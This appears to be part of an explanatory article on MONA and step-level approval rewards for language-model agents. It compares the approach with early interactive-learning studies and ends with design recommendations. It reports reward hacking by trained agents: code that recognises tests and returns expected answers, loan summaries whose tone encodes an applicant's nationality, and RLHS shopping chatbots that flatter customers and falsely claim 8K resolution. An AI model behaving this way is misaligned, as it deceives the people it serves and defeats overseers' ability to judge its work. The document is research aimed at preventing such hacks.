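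An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports the worry. In the loan task, they replaced the first step's approval with a measured result, which was whether a frozen model made the right loan decision after reading the agent's summary. The agent still optimized one step at a time, yet its summaries led to decisions that depended on nationality. Training did not change the frozen model, so it could not learn to cooperate with the agent, but the agent could learn how the model would respond.

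Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task personally | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Depends on the overseer's foresight |
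| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a hack and count its high reward as success |
| Finishes the task personally in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator, and scores the result | Prevents only hacks that the simulator cannot reproduce |
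| Lets the agent finish in reality, and scores the result | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one and carrying it out. The frozen-model experiment is an example of the fourth. Below that, the order is a reasoned guess, and they leave testing the whole list in a realistic setting to future work.

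Liang and others proposed in 2025 to show human raters the simulated consequences of an AI's answer before they judge it, so that the AI gains less from flattering them. MONA can't prevent flattery within a single answer, so the choice between foresight and this kind of hindsight depends partly on which kind of reward hacking worries a designer more. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight combined with other defences against single-step hacks.

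### Limits

In the coding task, an agent could also cheat within the second step by writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, and that the penalty for long code made it not worthwhile. Lindner and his coauthors argue that such hacks are easier to detect than plans spread over many steps. The method therefore depends heavily on each step being too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. For a very capable agent, nobody knows how small that is.

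Agents trained with MONA also miss good plans that no overseer would foresee. An example in the MONA paper is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at the time, and they recognized its brilliance only after the game. An agent trained on those experts' approval would probably not have learned it. Accepting this loss makes sense only if designers distrust their measure of success, so it isn't justified in Go, where the measure is exact.

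An agent's safety does not change steadily with its horizon either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also end up reward hacking if the steps that set up the hack happen to score well.

The MONA researchers also tried a fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, but left it out of the main results. They had expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored ways of signalling their limits to each other but always returned to competitive bidding, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

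For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended monitoring for reward hacking rather than using MONA. They advised developers to consider MONA when they could no longer trust their monitors to catch reward hacking or could not tolerate even rare hidden failures. They tested MONA in experiments and did not report a released model trained with it.

In the comments on their blog post, a reader asked whether an agent trained this way to use a computer would simply learn to please its judges. One reply gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking link, so the agent would be inefficient rather than useless. The reply also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each click. The score would then depend slightly on the outcome, but the agent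 would make fewer silly mistakes.

### A follow-up with learned approval

In the camera task, the overseer's approval was close to ideal because the researchers computed it from a policy that already behaved well. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied what happens when a program must learn the approval from examples. He trained one classifier to predict whether an action was part of the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it was part of the hack, then used the difference between their predictions as the approval reward.

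| Agent | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released by the DeepMind team, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. The third is Heath's own result, from an agent that never hacked but also failed to do the task in about 88% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may reflect an approval signal too weak to teach anything. Longer training could produce either the intended behaviour or the hacking.

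### The debt to interactive learning

Farquhar and colleagues credit the term "non-myopic approval" to Christiano's proposals. Christiano starts from the worry that intelligent machines will pursue goals of their own, and relates his idea to philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on specifying values indirectly. His argument does not draw on TAMER, although the two rules are similar.

The MONA paper discusses interactive learning in a short passage on related work. It cites MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment for the finding that human feedback often contains foresight, Knox and colleagues' work on preferences for the idea that feedback can be modelled as an advantage function, and Knox and Stone's 2012 paper on discounting for the practice of optimizing feedback myopically. It describes these findings as complementary to its own and notes that the earlier work was not about reward hacking.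 Brad Knox, who led the second and third of these studies, commented on a draft of the MONA paper.

The dog experiment does not fully support the first citation, because trainers who changed their feedback to suit the dog's past behaviour were not necessarily predicting its future behaviour. MONA's experiments could not show whether people make such predictions, because none of them used a human overseer. The approval came from a language model in the coding and loan tasks, and from a computed value function in the grid task.

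## Which findings carry over to step rewards for present agents

Approval-based training rests on the same assumption as TAMER, that a score for one step can take later steps into account. The evidence for this assumption comes from people watching robots, a virtual dog and simple games. Language-model agents instead act through messages and tool calls, which are requests to another program, for example to search the web or run a script.

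| Condition | Early studies | Step rewards for language-model agents | Effect on the old evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step length | 33 ms on a wheeled robot, 800 ms on the grid | A tool call, a message or a page of code | Credit is easier to assign, but one step can now hide a cheat |
| Task length | 19 moves on the shortest route | From two steps to a long working session | Untested on long tasks |
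| Knowledge of the route | Trainers had walked it or watched it | Overseers may not know a good route | Much weaker |
| Feedback | A rating after every move, or hundreds of key presses in a session | One score per step, often from another model | People can judge only a small sample |
| Learner | A small model and a few minutes of practice | A pretrained language model and thousands of scored examples | Says nothing about agents that try to look good |
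| Timing of the judgement | After the step, often after whole earlier runs | Before the step's consequences | Only part of the evidence applies |

### Steps, tasks and what the overseer knows

Present agents take longer steps, so an overseer can score a particular tool call. The score then clearly refers to that action, and the agent does not need TAMER's delay windows or COACH's traces to match feedback to actions.

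But learning only from the next signal allows more planning now than it did on the grid, where the agent chose one of four moves at a time. A single score for a page of code trains hundreds of small choices together, so the agent can plan as far ahead as the end of the page. Farquhar and colleagues suggest starting from a natural unit, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a web server, and shrinking it to the largest unit that the designers can evaluate accurately. The early experiments don't help in choosing that size, because a robot can do little in 800 milliseconds that its trainer would miss.

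Longer tasks require more accurate judgement. If an overseer prefers the better step 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the run, the agent completes a 19-step route 83% of the time and a 200-step task 13% of the time. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so these figures are pessimistic, but no early study tested trainers on anything like 200 connected decisions. The grid also had only 30 cells with four moves each, whereas a language-model agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice and so has to generalize from nearly every score.

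The trainers' knowledge of the route matters more than either of these differences. Overseers of more capable agents will often have to judge steps toward a solution they could not have found themselves, which trainers in the early studies rarely had to do.

### How much hindsight the early signals contained

MONA does not allow approval to be based on outcomes, which rules out several automatic ways of scoring steps, including methods that finish the task from a given step many times and count the successes. The early trainers had no such rule, and outcomes affected their feedback in several ways.

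The trainers saw each step's immediate effect. MacGlashan and colleagues had people watch the dog move from one tile to the next and then rate the move. Knox and Stone's screen showed wheel tracks leading from the robot's last cell on the grid, and their algorithm credited each key press to what the robot had been doing 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier.

This kind of hindsight probably made little difference. A move up on a grid leads to the cell above unless there is a wall, so a trainer could have predicted the result before the move. Tool calls are less predictable. A well-aimed search may return nothing because a site is down, while a vague one may happen to find something useful. An overseer who scores searches after reading the results is partly rewarding luck, and gives the agent a reason to influence those results.

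Trainers also waited for results. The Bowling trainers tended to respond once the pins had fallen, and the robot trainer in the COACH study gave the +4 after the robot reached the cylinder. Knox and Stone's instructions described the keys as rewarding or punishing "recent behavior", and trainers could choose their own strategy, such as a large reward at the goal. Feedback given after an outcome can't show that people judge well without one.

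The third source was memory. The dog's trainers had already watched the routes. The grid trainers had walked theirs, and had then practised teaching until the robot had reached the water twice or taken 200 steps. MONA's rule allows an overseer to use this kind of experience because it comes from other runs. Over a long training process, though, this could let outcomes influence the overseer's approval again. An overseer who reviews finished runs and notices that those with a certain opening earn high rewards may start approving that opening. If those runs were hacks, the agent's past behaviour will have led the overseer to approve the first step of a hack.

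| Early result | What people had seen when they judged | Support for approval without outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid route to the water | The move, and the whole route beforehand | Good for familiar, predictable tasks |
| Virtual dog | The move, and two full runs beforehand | Good for recognizing a known route |
| Tetris | The piece landing, but not the rest of the game | Some, though trainers had practised |
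| Delivery-van comparisons | A clip that could end before the trip did | The best available, in a game they had been taught |
| Bowling | The pins falling, in most cases | Almost none |
| Robot led to the cylinder | The finished behaviour | None |

The older evidence supports the claim that people can give useful scores before a task ends, if the task is short and they know what a good route looks like. Approval-based training also needs people to forecast the consequences of unfamiliar steps, and this ability remains almost untested. The findings about how agents use the scores carry over much better, because they hold whether the scores came from foresight, hindsight or a checklist.

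*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) presents a design that could separate foresight from hindsight. One question is how likely an agent is to finish its task within the remaining steps if it takes a given action and then continues with the same policy. The answer is an action value, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Another question is whether the action made useful progress, with a warning that later success does not make an unnecessary detour useful.

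The judge answers the same questions under two conditions: seeing only the run so far, and seeing the whole run. The difference between the answers measures how much the outcome affects the judgement. Giving human overseers both versions, on tasks they have not done themselves, would test the assumption directly.

### How people rate agents' steps now

Recent human labels of agents' work are often made with hindsight by design. For *OSReward* (2026), which tests programs that judge computer-using agents, three annotators independently label each run after reading every screenshot, thought and action. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators see the full run while they check errors that a judge model has marked at particular points in it. Both procedures make sense for finding out whether an agent succeeded or where it went wrong, but they don't show what the annotators would have said during the run.

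These reviews are also slow. Annotators for *Counsel* needed about 20 minutes per run on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and about 30 on DA-Code, which tests data analysis.

People can agree closely on the quality of single steps if they have detailed criteria. For *ClawTrack* (2026), three experts, each with at least three years of professional experience, scored 50 turns of agents' work on four aspects of the process, using guides written for each task. Their agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.874, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model's scores, based on the same guides, had a correlation of 0.912 with the experts' average. The correlation was slightly lower (0.886) for whether the agent had checked its results enough, which is more a matter of opinion.

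*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that successive versions of an automatic verifier consistently agreed less with human labels on process than on outcome in all three settings tested. The paper attributes this to process judgements being more subjective, though the verifier may also have been worse at them.

Scoring guides may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A guide defines a good step in advance, so experts may agree because they are applying the same checklist. Their scores are then consistent, like those of a trainer comparing the dog with a known route, but this consistency does not show that high-scoring steps lead to success.

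Outcome labels can also be wrong. In the same verifier paper, an expert re-examined 30 high-quality runs that an earlier dataset had marked as successful and judged that eight had failed. In one of the eight, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but stopped at one with a phone screenshot.

### Agents that learn to look good

The early agents could not flatter their trainers or disguise a bad move. A robot on a grid could only move up, down, left or right, and its trainer could see when it went the wrong way. Far-sighted agents did move in circles to collect praise, but this loophole depended on the sequence of moves, and the trainer could still see what each move was.

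An agent with more actions to choose from can more easily find ones that the overseer overrates. Suppose all the candidate steps are equally good and the overseer's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the step that looks best is overrated by about 1 point when there are four candidates and by about 3.2 points when there are 1,000, even though the overseer is equally careful in both cases. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat the overrated steps.

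*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version, the model judged right after the conversation and purchase decision. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement.

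The researchers also calculated each customer's true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. As training on immediate judgements continued, satisfaction rose but true utility fell. One chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when none did.

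Two hundred people then each talked to one of the two kinds of chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
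| Judgements after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers initially rated the two chatbots almost the same, although those of the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Among them, initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

This is the clearest warning against transferring the old results, with two reservations. The feedback used in training came from a language model, and people only tested the finished chatbots. The customers also had to rely on the chatbot for facts they couldn't check, so their forecasts depended on what it told them. An overseer who can open the product page can check whether a television has 8K resolution. This doesn't require hindsight, because the answer doesn't depend on what happens after the step. An approval can therefore include fact-checking and still exclude outcomes.

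Farquhar and colleagues let the agent explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely. The warning is relevant to a shopping chatbot because most of what it does is explain.

A transcript from their loan experiment shows how hard it would be for someone reading one step at a time to detect the problem. An applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the ordinarily trained agent wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that the margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. Either summary could pass as fair, and only comparing them reveals that the tone encodes her nationality. Short-sighted training removes the agent's incentive to develop such a code, but not its incentive to impress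 the overseer within a step.

Liang and colleagues would deal with the remaining incentive by adding hindsight, which MONA excludes. They argue that a customer's forecast depends on beliefs that the chatbot has shaped, while a simulator that never sees the conversation can't be misled by it. But their conversations led to a single purchase, and they acknowledge that longer processes may need other forms of hindsight. In such processes the agent might learn to influence what happens later in the simulation, as the summarizing agent did when a frozen model finished the loan task. No test of either remedy covers both problems at once.

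### Consequences for design

Each recommendation has a label for how well it is supported. "Shown" means an experiment or proof supports it, at least in a small task. "Inferred" means it follows from such a result but has not been tested directly on language-model agents. "Conjectured" means it rests on analogy.

**Approvals that already account for the future should not be added up (the evidence comes from small tasks).** Marklund and colleagues proved that an agent that mistakes values for rewards can stay in an intermediate state forever. Exact advantages measured against one fixed policy can be added up safely, but people's ratings did not behave like those advantages.

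A designer who wants a longer horizon can use a variant that Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia. It adds up the immediate rewards for the next few steps and counts the approval only once, at the end. In the corridor, each of the first two steps from cell 0 gives a reward of −1, and an overseer who values cell 2 at −1 brings the total to −3, the correct value of cell 0. Adding the value of the new cell after each step would give −5. In the camera task, however, the longer horizon made reward hacking more common.

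**Step rewards need a fixed, stated baseline (inferred).** The virtual dog's trainers praised or criticized the same step depending on what the dog had done before. An overseer used to an agent that never tests its code may praise a single careless test, while one who compares the agent to a good engineer would criticize it. Averaging their scores hides their different standards.

The question for the overseer should therefore state what the step is being compared with and who will continue afterwards. The value question in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* covers who continues by specifying the agent's own policy and the remaining steps. Wording alone may not be enough, since the delivery-van raters shifted toward judging by regret when they were taught to compute it, but barely shifted when the question was changed. One overseer could also score several candidate steps from the same point together,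 so that any baseline the overseer has in mind applies to all of them and cancels out when the agent compares them.

**Judgements should be collected again as the policy changes (inferred).** Old praise may apply only to an earlier version of the agent, and TAMER's trouble with fading rewards shows that mixing signals from different stages of training can undo correct behaviour. A more capable agent will also produce steps unlike any that its overseer, or a model trained to imitate the overseer, has judged before.

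At the speeds reported in *Counsel*, one person would need roughly 330 to 500 hours to review 1,000 runs, and as long again for every new round. Designers will probably have to let a model do most of the scoring and have people check samples, which should come from the current agent. Similarly, *OSReward* collects runs from many different agents because a judge should be given the kind of runs it will score in use.

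**The balance of praise and criticism is worth checking.** Human trainers have been shown to give more praise than criticism, and model overseers are conjectured to do the same. This does little harm if the agent learns from one step at a time. But if anything adds the scores up, such as a longer horizon or a rule that selects the runs with the highest total, the agent can score higher by taking more steps. For example, if an ordinary tool call earns 0.2 on average, a run with 50 calls scores 10, while one that does the same job in 10 calls scores 2.

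A good way to check step rewards for positive circuits is to find sequences that return the agent to where it started, such as changing a file and then undoing the change, and see whether their scores add up to more than zero. This is a better test than the overall ratio of praise to criticism, which is not sufficient because half of the grid trainers who gave more criticism than praise still created a positive circuit.

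**The agent will probably learn routes rather than goals (shown on the grid, conjectured for language-model agents).** Knox and Stone's short-sighted agents got stuck when an obstacle blocked their route, but they had learned only from their trainers' signals. A language model usually has the goal in its instructions and has learned a good deal about how to reach such goals, so it may find another way when a familiar one fails.

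Approval could still weaken that ability by rewarding the overseer's usual procedure over other sound ones. Designers can test for this much as Knox and Stone did, by training the agent with all its tools, then disabling one it normally uses and checking whether it still completes the task. They should run the same test on the model before approval training, since a failure might only mean that the model never knew another way to do the task.
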